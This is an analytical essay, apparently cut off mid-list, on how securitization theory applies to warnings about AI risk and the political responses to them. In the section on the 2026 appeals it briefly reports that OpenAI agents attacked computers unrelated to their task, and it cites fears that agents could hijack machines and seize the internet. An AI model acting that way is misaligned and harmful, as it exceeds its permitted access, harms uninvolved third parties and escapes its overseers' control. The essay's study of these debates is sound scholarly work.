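# Securitization Theory and the Framing of AI Risk

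## What does it mean to say that an issue has been securitized?

An issue has been securitized when people have come to accept and handle it as a security matter, which in turn justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The idea comes from international relations, the academic study of politics between states. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, borrowed the word from banking in 1989. In 1998 he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory, and their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. Scholars have since applied it to migration, religion, climate change and epidemics, and lately to artificial intelligence. They use it to explain how a danger comes to count as a security threat. Calling an issue "securitized" does not imply that the danger is real or that it is imagined.

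Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, read twenty-five texts on AI from American government agencies, technical organisations and the press, and found more than one kind of security language. Some texts named an enemy and called for extraordinary action. Others described risks for regulators to manage, and two made no security claim. The claim that AI "has been securitized" therefore needs to be made more specific before anyone can test it.

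### The problem of a word that covers everything

During the Cold War, most security specialists studied armies and weapons. By the 1980s, a growing number of scholars wanted to treat poverty, pollution and migration as dangers too. Buzan set out this broader view systematically in *People, States and Fear* (1983, second edition 1991). In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson call the second edition a milestone because Buzan explained how insecurity arises in five connected sectors: military, political, societal, economic and environmental.

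Wæver, his colleague, saw merit in this but also a difficulty. If pollution, welfare and cultural identity are all security issues, it is unclear what is not. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) takes as its example Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had tied security to the four human needs of survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost any misfortune frustrates one of these needs and so becomes a security problem, and "security" comes to mean whatever is politically desirable. Wæver wrote that this kind of widening expands security until it takes in "the whole social and political agenda".

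Wæver also worried about how the label changes an issue, because the word "security" has historically centred on defence and the state. When people call environmental damage a security problem, they begin to picture an attacker and a government whose job is to repel it. Wæver remarked that this is "not always an improvement", and he rejected the common assumption that more security is always better.

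He still thought security could cover non-military threats, provided they shared what had made war special. A state that loses a war may lose the power to decide anything else for itself, so the war has to come before all other questions. An economic or ecological disaster could in principle have the same effect, and where it does, the issue is just as urgent and the state makes the same claim to extraordinary means. But he rejected adding new things to protect, such as the individual or the world, because, he argued, "security" had no settled meaning apart from the security of states.

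Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, combined the two men's positions. They kept the wide agenda and answered the charge of incoherence by treating security as a particular kind of politics that can occur in any sector. They also relaxed Wæver's restriction to the state, so that the thing in danger could be a nation's identity or the planet's climate. Without that change the theory would be of little use for analysing AI, since many warnings about AI concern humanity as a whole.

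### The parts of the model

Wæver used the work of J. L. Austin, a philosopher of language, to explain what makes something a security problem, if not its size. Austin pointed out that people do things by saying certain sentences. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, helps to make a marriage rather than report one. Wæver argued that a state's representative who says "security" similarly moves an issue into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block the danger. In 1995 he even wrote that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be one.

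The 1998 book gave the audience a part in the process. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) notes that the book now called the speech act a "securitizing move", which became securitization only with the consent of an audience.

The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the move, usually a minister or government, though the book also lists bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The actor declares that something faces an existential threat, which means a threat to its survival. What counts as survival depends on what is threatened. A state can lose its sovereignty, a religious community can lose its identity, and a species can die out.

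The referent object is the thing under threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory entry on the theory, quotes the book's definition, which has two conditions. People must see the object as existentially threatened, and it must have a legitimate claim to survive. The second condition excludes many things, such as a drug cartel, which may face extinction but has no legitimate claim to be saved through emergency powers.

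The audience is the group whose acceptance the move needs, such as a legislature, a government or the public. The actor wants them to accept exceptional measures, meaning actions that set aside normal rules of debate, disclosure or law on the ground that survival is at stake. The book requires only that the argument gain "enough resonance" to create a platform from which someone could legitimize emergency measures, even if nobody has used it yet (quoted in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016, *‘Securitization’ revisited*).

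Certain facilitating conditions make a securitizing move more likely to succeed, though they do not guarantee success. McDonald lists them as the form of the act, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat. A warning therefore does better if it follows the familiar pattern of mortal danger and urgent remedy, if the speaker is a president or a general, and if the audience can remember a similar threat.

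Baele and Thomson apply the model to the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. National leaders were the securitizing actors. Emmanuel Macron, for example, declared France "at war" in March 2020. The virus was the threat, and the nation and its people were the referent objects. Citizens were the audience, and the exceptional measures included curfews and lockdowns. Sweden largely avoided this language and appealed to individual responsibility instead. The theory is meant to explain contrasts like this one, which the biology of the virus cannot explain.

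### From non-political to securitized

The Copenhagen model places every issue on a scale from non-political to politicized to securitized, and issues can move along it. Most politicians and most of the public take no interest in a non-political issue. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so officials make decisions about it, spend money on it and answer their critics under the usual rules. When an issue is securitized, those in charge may go beyond those rules. Desecuritization returns an issue from security handling to ordinary politics. Copenhagen School scholars generally preferred it because they thought security handling leaves less room for argument.

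An issue's place on the scale need not match the harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year. Since September 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify large surveillance programmes and the suspension of civil rights, while they still deal with road deaths through speed limits and transport budgets.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give an AI example on each side of the upper boundary. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report how they trained the models and how the models performed in evaluations. Drug companies and aircraft makers have similar duties, which governments introduced without having to declare an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think AI would probably have to be securitized before a government or an international agency could register,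 monitor and control every system above some level of capability.

A speaker can describe an issue as a matter of survival without changing how it is treated, so the model separates a securitizing move from its success. The two are easy to confuse in practice because researchers can find moves by reading speeches but need evidence about the audience to establish acceptance. Research has also favoured moves that succeeded, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out, which probably makes audiences seem more receptive than they are. Even a long list of alarming statements about AI is therefore evidence only of moves, and does not show that AI has been securitized.

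### Threat logic, risk logic and ordinary politics

The scale has a gap near the top, because many official documents treat an issue as a security matter without naming an enemy or claiming that anything's survival is at stake. Corry (2012) gave an account of this kind of security language, which scholars call risk logic or riskification to distinguish it from the threat logic of the original model. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann (2016) drew a similar line in their work on climate change. In risk language, they argue, the dangers are diffuse and often have no clearly defined "other" behind them. Rhinard and colleagues (2024) then put both logics and ordinary politics into a single scheme. The table follows the version that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for AI.

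| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the problem | Direct harm that endangers the existence of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The most useful balance with other goods |
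| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

An emergency can end if the threat is defeated, but a risk never quite goes away, so the response to it becomes a permanent part of administration. In Corry's account of risk, long-term planning replaces emergency action, and security no longer depends on a claim about survival.

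Risk logic is not securitization under the strict 1998 definition, because it involves neither an existential threat nor exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nonetheless call it "risk-based securitization". Either usage is defensible, but a reader who reads that AI is now securitized should check which one the writer means.

An example may make the differences easier to see. Suppose criminals and foreign intelligence services use AI to write malware, which is software that damages or takes over other people's computers. An interior minister has to address parliament about it. The three statements below are invented.

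In the first, the minister says, "A hostile state is using AI to build weapons against our power stations and hospitals. If we wait for the usual procedures, there may be no country left to defend." This is threat logic, with an enemy, a referent object (the country) and no time to lose. It invites secret counter-attacks on foreign networks, or a power to shut down an AI service by ministerial order without a hearing.

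In the second, she says: "AI has made malware cheaper to write, and many of our hospitals run old software. Neither fact will change soon, and we need wider margins of safety." Here the minister talks about causes and no longer mentions an enemy. This risk logic points towards measures with no end date: tests of AI models before release, a duty to report attacks, and backup systems in hospitals.

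In the third, she says: "The tools that help criminals write malware also help our programmers write useful software. How much of that benefit are we willing to give up, and who should pay for the protection?" This is ordinary politics, and it leads to a public consultation, perhaps a liability rule for software companies, and an argument over whether to fund hospital computers before nurses' pay.

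The three speeches rest on the same facts and could lead to some of the same policies. Any of them might lead to a test before release, for example. They differ most in how they make an opponent look. A member of parliament who calls the third plan too expensive is doing her job, but if she says the same of the first, she will seem careless of the nation's survival. The first speech is still only a securitizing move. If parliament responds with a request for evidence and a draft bill, the issue stays politicized.

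### Who has to be convinced?

But parliament isn't obviously the audience that counts. The minister might care more about the public, the intelligence services or the companies that run the models. The 1998 book has little on this, and Wæver has since conceded that "audience" needs a better definition and probably some differentiation. McDonald complains that the theory doesn't adequately explain how we know when securitization has happened.

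Stritzel (2007) traces such problems to tensions within the theory. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, locates one of these tensions in what the theory borrows from Austin. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or promising (the illocutionary act), from the effect of the words on listeners, such as fear or consent (the perlocutionary effect). An illocutionary act succeeds by convention, so a couple are married once the right people have said the right words in the right setting, whatever the guests think. But securitization fails unless the listeners respond, so it depends on the perlocutionary effect, which convention can't guarantee. If Balzacq is right, a wedding is a misleading model for securitization, and anyone who says that an issue has been securitized needs some evidence about the listeners.

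Balzacq's own remedy is to look for the "empowering audience", which has a direct causal connection with the issue and can enable the actor to adopt measures against the threat. He combines this with Paul Roe's distinction between moral support and formal support, such as a vote. Roe had studied the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not have public opinion behind him, but he obtained Parliament's agreement, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq holds that moral support is generally necessary but never sufficient alone, while a formal decision is generally both necessary and sufficient. The Iraq case fits his claim about formal decisions better than his claim about moral support. In the malware example, the empowering audience would be parliament if the minister needs a new law, and perhaps only the cabinet if she does not.

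Other scholars distinguish several audiences. Mark Salter separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, so an argument that persuades engineers may fail to persuade television viewers. Juha Vuori argues that the standard of success depends on the speaker's purpose. Someone who wants to put an issue on the agenda needs a different response from someone who wants to deter an enemy or justify what the government has already done.

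Scholars also disagree about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim that something is a threat. Jackson, who studied trafficking in post-Soviet Central Asia, proposed treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka reply that policies change gradually, which makes this sign hard to interpret. A recorded vote is much clearer, but Balzacq admits that strictly requiring visible assent would exclude images of threat that spread through a society without any audience explicitly agreeing to them. Dropping the requirement entirely, however, would mean abandoning the idea that speaker and audience create a security issue together. As a compromise, he treats the audience as one of several elements of the explanation.

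This seems a sensible compromise for AI. When a legislature grants new powers, one can ask who voted for them and what persuaded those members. But when officials act under powers they already hold, there may be no real audience, so testing for assent is of little use.

### When does a measure count as exceptional?

Nobody has settled how far a measure must depart from the normal before it counts as exceptional. Basaran found that states often use the most ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, even though these zones look like a clear exception to liberal government. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka take her study to show that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether an issue has been securitized. The Paris School, the strand of the theory that studies the routine practices of security professionals, focuses on cases of this kind.

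What counts as normal also differs between countries. Baele and Thomson report doubts about whether the model applies in countries without liberal democracy, where rulers may have few rules of open debate to set aside. Vuori, who worked on China, thinks it does if one adapts the ideas of audience and extraordinary politics.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI illustrates the problem. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class its language as mainly risk logic, and they find something exceptional in it, partly because the order ties AI to national security. They also say that its reporting requirement fits comfortably within normal politics. Both judgments are reasonable, but a researcher who looked only at the order's language would place it at a different point on the scale than one who looked only at the reporting requirement.

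One solution is to drop the adjective. In Balzacq's definition, the actor calls for a "customized policy" that is made for the particular threat and must begin immediately. Airport waiting zones could then count. But legislators write many laws for particular problems, often in a hurry, and few of them have much to do with security.

The other way is to keep the original idea and make the comparison explicit. On the Copenhagen view, securitization frees an actor from rules that would otherwise bind it, so the analyst can name the rule in question. For an AI measure, this might mean looking at how the same government treats medicines or aircraft, as with the reporting duty, and asking whether AI developers or officials face something those industries do not. This gives no fixed threshold. Two careful people could still disagree about a licensing scheme for frontier models, the most capable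 general-purpose systems of their time, but they would have to say which ordinary procedure they were comparing it with.

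## Who has presented AI as a threat to human survival, and who has accepted the claim?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known warning that AI could end human life, a single sentence with a long list of signatories. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a licensing scheme or any other measure.

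The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. The other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, as well as professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, AI professors from Chinese universities, and a former president of Estonia.

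### A warning without a measure

The threat in the sentence is extinction through AI. The signatories do not name the referent object, but they can only mean humanity. They do not need to argue that humanity has a legitimate claim to survive, because hardly anyone disputes it.

The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war help as facilitating conditions do. In May 2023 every reader could remember a pandemic, and nuclear war is the standard example of a danger that all countries share. But the comparisons suggest different policies. Governments responded to Covid-19 with curfews and vaccines, and to nuclear weapons with deterrence, secrecy and treaties. A reader cannot tell which of these the signatories would want for AI.

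The wording is also milder than the subject. "Mitigate" and "priority" are words people use when they manage risks and draw up budgets, so they belong to risk logic and ordinary politics. The sentence contains no call to suspend any rules.

Whether this is a full securitizing move depends on how broadly the term is defined. The signatories present AI as an existential threat, but they claim no right to exceptional measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, treats stories of existential risk as securitizing moves because they mobilise political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. On that broad view, almost any successful warning would qualify, and the term would run into the difficulty that Wæver found in the widened idea of security.

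The preamble to the sentence, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), suggests a more modest purpose. It says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the signatories hoped to "open up discussion". Copenhagen scholars worry that security language closes discussion down. Under Vuori's distinction between purposes, the statement looks like an attempt to put an issue on the agenda, so its success should be judged by whether politicians took the issue up.

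An appeal from two months earlier fits the model better. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for an immediate six-month pause in the training of AI systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, quote its question of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter had a threat, a referent object, a deadline and a measure. But it was addressed mainly to companies, and no pause followed. Amodei, who signed the extinction sentence, has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023. People who disagreed about what to do could still sign the vaguer extinction sentence.

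### Existential stakes and administrative remedies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Western and Chinese scientists. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started them in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

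At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", Silicon UK reported, which is as stark as the language of the 2023 sentence. They recalled how scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes limits that no AI system should cross, which states would enforce through domestic regulation and international cooperation.

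At the Venice meeting in September 2024, scientists worked on enforcement. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers of frontier models would have to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body could later set standards and help verify that states apply them, and states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. The scientists also asked for emergency preparedness because, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they thought the risks might emerge at any time.

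These requests are demanding, but they are mostly for administration, much as a drug company has to show a regulator that its product is safe. The scale from politicized to securitized assumes that existential stakes and exceptional measures go together, but the IDAIS statements describe existential stakes and ask mostly for ordinary regulation. However, if Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are right that international control of this kind would probably require securitization first, states may build the managed system the scientists want only after accepting that AI threatens human survival.

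Chinese officials have listened to at least some of this. The day after the Beijing discussions, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account. In July 2025 scientists signed the Shanghai statement alongside China's World AI Conference. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned there of a loss of control if AI systems begin to improve themselves. China also proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but gave few details and no clear timetable. An expert with access to the leadership has therefore repeated the warning, but it is harder to identify a rule that resulted from it.

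### What European and American lawmakers granted

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. By doing so she moved from audience to securitizing actor. The Parliament was then negotiating the EU's AI Act, so the speech was a good occasion to ask for emergency powers, but she did not ask for any.

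In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that seconds after accepting the claim, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. She accepted the claim in words, but by his account she wanted lighter rules than those already proposed. The Act still became binding law in 2024, with duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

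The European Commission did give a role to Bengio, one of the people who had raised the alarm. Bareis and colleagues note that in October 2024 he became chair of a working group on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It provided for an oversight board, mandatory safety tests and legal liability for developers, and it referred to catastrophic harms from models "not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In Balzacq's terms, the bill failed because it lacked formal support, regardless of what legislators and the public thought of the danger.

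Official interest was uneven after that. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Company safety frameworks were discussed in hotels around the city because the summit had no room for them. A year later, at another international summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that his government nevertheless signed the main declaration, which critics called generic promises.

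### The appeals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that the whole industry slow down. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over "the entire internet" with a network of hijacked machines.

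This is a much fuller securitizing move than the sentence he signed in 2023, with a recent event, a short deadline and a plan. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

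Amodei compares the first step to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks, so it has a clear precedent in ordinary regulation. The second step is harder to fit within existing rules because competition law normally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the plan as including an antitrust waiver. This is the clearest example in any of the appeals of a normal rule that would have to be set aside. However, legislatures have exempted other industries from competition law without claiming that survival was at stake.

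Other company leaders approved quickly. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the full plan.

On 23 September Amodei, Altman and Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, and the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that speakers at a later debate had already called the misuse of AI a possible existential threat to humanity. This time Amodei and Altman, the heads of two leading developers, made the case in person. Amodei called the governance of AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI,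 Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Bengio told members they faced "an unprecedented threat".

This is the language of threat logic, used before the one international body that can authorise force, but the requests themselves were far more modest. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman asked that elected governments share in decisions that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make, which is close to asking for politicization.

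The members' answers varied. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and France's foreign minister called for an international framework. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Kratsios, representing the United States, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. In the remarks Hürriyet Daily News reports, nobody proposed a measure beyond the usual business of states.

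### A refusal followed by an agreement

President Trump responded to Amodei's essay within three days, calling the fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. The day before the Security Council met, he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

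A week later he signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

This sequence fits poorly with Jackson's proposal to treat a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat, because an observer could not have predicted Trump's or von der Leyen's policies from their statements. Trump explicitly rejected the claim, then signed a document that overlaps with what the claimants wanted. Although von der Leyen explicitly accepted it, she praised voluntary rules and, if Kayser-Bril is right, tried to weaken a law that would bind the companies.

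China's response also had two sides. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. At the White House on 24 September, however, Xi Jinping said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. These positions are compatible, because a government can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject Amodei's plan for addressing the danger.

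Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, this time with proposals for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles:

- Frontier companies assess the risks when they begin to train a new model or to use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the authorities can block the training, internal use or release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.
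- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Authorities can stop a model whose safety and security measures lag behind its capabilities.

Amodei would let American states add stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for damage caused by their negligence. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he considers self-regulation insufficient and wants compliance to be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine. Such comparisons help to show that a measure belongs to normal politics. Most of his proposals fit them, since medicines agencies also decide whether a trial may begin, but the compulsory wait before a company can use its own product for research has no obvious equivalent.

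The intended audience had changed as well. A Bulgarian news article, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, reports that Anthropic was preparing for a Congress under Democratic control from January 2027. A fuller description of the danger cannot persuade a president who calls it a hoax. Congress is the better candidate for an empowering audience in Balzacq's sense because it can pass a law, though it has not yet voted.

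### When the speaker builds the danger

In most studies of securitization, the speaker warns of something that other people do, as when a minister warns of terrorism. Altman and Amodei, however, warn of systems that their own companies are building and that they say they will keep building. Kayser-Bril remarks that even the nuclear industry always played down the catastrophes its reactors might cause.

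The builders know the systems better than almost anyone, which makes their warning more credible, but they also profit from the systems and could stop building them, which makes it less so. Amodei and Bengio both signed the 2023 sentence, but they disagree about who is responsible for the danger. Amodei says that if Anthropic did not build AI, the technology might end up with authoritarian powers, and that a careful company can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. Bengio rejected part of this reasoning before the Security Council, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in it.

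Critics have drawn harsher conclusions. Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote the prospect of human-level AI to raise their own value, and that a developer who says AI may escape control is certain to be noticed. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Only one paper dealt explicitly with the strategic interests of the big technology companies. The review is good evidence of a gap in the academic literature, but it isn't evidence of what executives intend, and Bareis and colleagues support their claim about company value only by argument.

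A second version is that the warnings serve as a distraction. Kayser-Bril notes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The theme reached von der Leyen in 2023, when European politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. He also points out that executives who signed the call for a pause did not pause. But he attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, omitting most of its signatories, and the Center for AI Safety said in the same press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already suffer. The timing fits his account, but it fits equally well with the explanation that ChatGPT had just startled many people, including scientists.

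On the political right, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and benefit established ones such as Anthropic. The argument has a respectable precedent in the work of the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, thinks all of these stories are false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 per cent or higher. He adds that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. For example, Bareis and colleagues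 quote Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year before he helped to found OpenAI.

Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products, but it leaves open whether they benefit from how the warning is received, as even a sincere speaker can. David Karpf (2026) makes this more careful charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. He adds that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank, whereas Amodei's September plan had no such penalty to back up its evaluators.

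The November proposals largely answer that last objection. A regulator who can block a model's training has real power over Anthropic, and a company that wanted only the appearance of control would have little reason to ask for continued civil liability. The cartel charge is also weaker, because the law would apply to frontier companies and not smaller ones. But it still has some force. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a shared limit on the pace of development tends to favor whichever company is already ahead.

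Anthropic's actions so far have been mixed. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work. In the same month it released two new frontier models and listed its shares on the stock exchange. Diario TI notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's idea of good practice remains "woefully inadequate", a complaint that the company takes its own warning too lightly.

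The charge of self-interest does little to explain where the warning came from, but it is more useful as a reason to examine what the companies gain from it. They gain most when a government repeats the warning and then leaves the rules to them, and they would gain much less from the law that Amodei now says he wants.

### Are people who use AI every day harder to alarm?

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI chatbots, mostly for everyday tasks such as emails and homework, and this familiarity may make warnings that AI threatens human survival harder to believe. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) offers a possible explanation based on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and familiar things in concrete detail. Claims about a rival's secret military AI meet little resistance because almost nobody has seen such a system, whereas people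 judge claims about commercial AI against their own experience.

Max has not tested this. As an example, he expects researchers who work with AI models every day to see gradual progress and manageable risks, but the survey Alexander cites suggests otherwise. More than half of the researchers at AI conferences, who presumably know these systems well, gave a catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance.

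The evidence on ordinary users is thinner. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examines what chatbot users write about their experience, and some of them fear that humans will "die out from AI". One described being "genuinely terrified" after following what experts say about the risk. Such posts show that daily contact with chatbots does not prevent this fear in everyone, but they cannot show how common the fear is. This user's alarm came from experts rather than the chatbot, so Max could still be right that experience with chatbots makes people less afraid. Testing this would require giving the same warning to heavy users and to people who rarely use a chatbot, then comparing how much each group's views changed.

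## Can AI become a security matter without anyone declaring an emergency?

Paris School scholars think it can. Two of the best known, Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studied how migration became a security issue in Europe and thought politicians' speeches explained only part of it. In *Security and Immigration* (2002), Bigo pointed to the daily work of police officers, intelligence analysts and border officials, who keep the statistics, run the databases and decide which travellers to stop. They also compete with one another for money and authority, and an agency that finds a new danger in its own field has a reason to ask for more of both. Outsiders without access to the files find it hard to argue with them.

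In *What's in an Act?* (2011), Huysmans called the small steps in this process "little security nothings". Nobody would describe a camera, a visa form or a watch list as a decision about a nation's survival, but together they change how a state treats people.

In *The Policy Tools of Securitization* (2008), Thierry Balzacq argues that a policy instrument such as a shared database has an idea of the threat built into it, and that it keeps shaping what officials do whatever ministers say. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database, for example, began in 2003 as a way to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. In 2013 EU lawmakers agreed to let police search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Asylum seekers' fingerprints became possible police evidence without anyone having to call asylum seekers a threat to Europe's survival.

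### What would count as evidence?

The Copenhagen and Paris accounts could each be right about different cases, so it helps to state beforehand what each predicts.

| | Declaration view | Practice view |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | A public claim that something's survival is at stake | Little or no such claim |
| Source of authority | An audience grants it, for example by a vote | Officials use powers they already hold |
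| If leaders play the danger down | The measure loses support | The measure continues |
| Where to look | Speeches, debates and votes | Budgets, security clearances, databases and the division of work between agencies |

The lack of a public speech is, on its own, weak evidence that no securitizing move occurred. A minister may have persuaded the cabinet in private, and Copenhagen scholars could count that as a securitizing move before a small audience. The evidence is stronger when a leader publicly dismisses a danger while the agencies under him gain authority over it.

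### The order that Trump first refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could exploit software weaknesses at an unprecedented pace, and withheld it from general release. The news alarmed bankers and divided the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted safeguards, especially for financial institutions, according to TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*, while David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, opposed regulation.

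Officials drafted an executive order under which companies would show the government their most advanced models before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one version allowed up to 90 days for this, while some companies wanted closer to 14. An early draft would reportedly have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

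Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and that the order "could've been a blocker". The president would normally be the obvious securitizing actor, but here he argued against the order.

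Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a reduced text. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, usually called Executive Order 14409, sets up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
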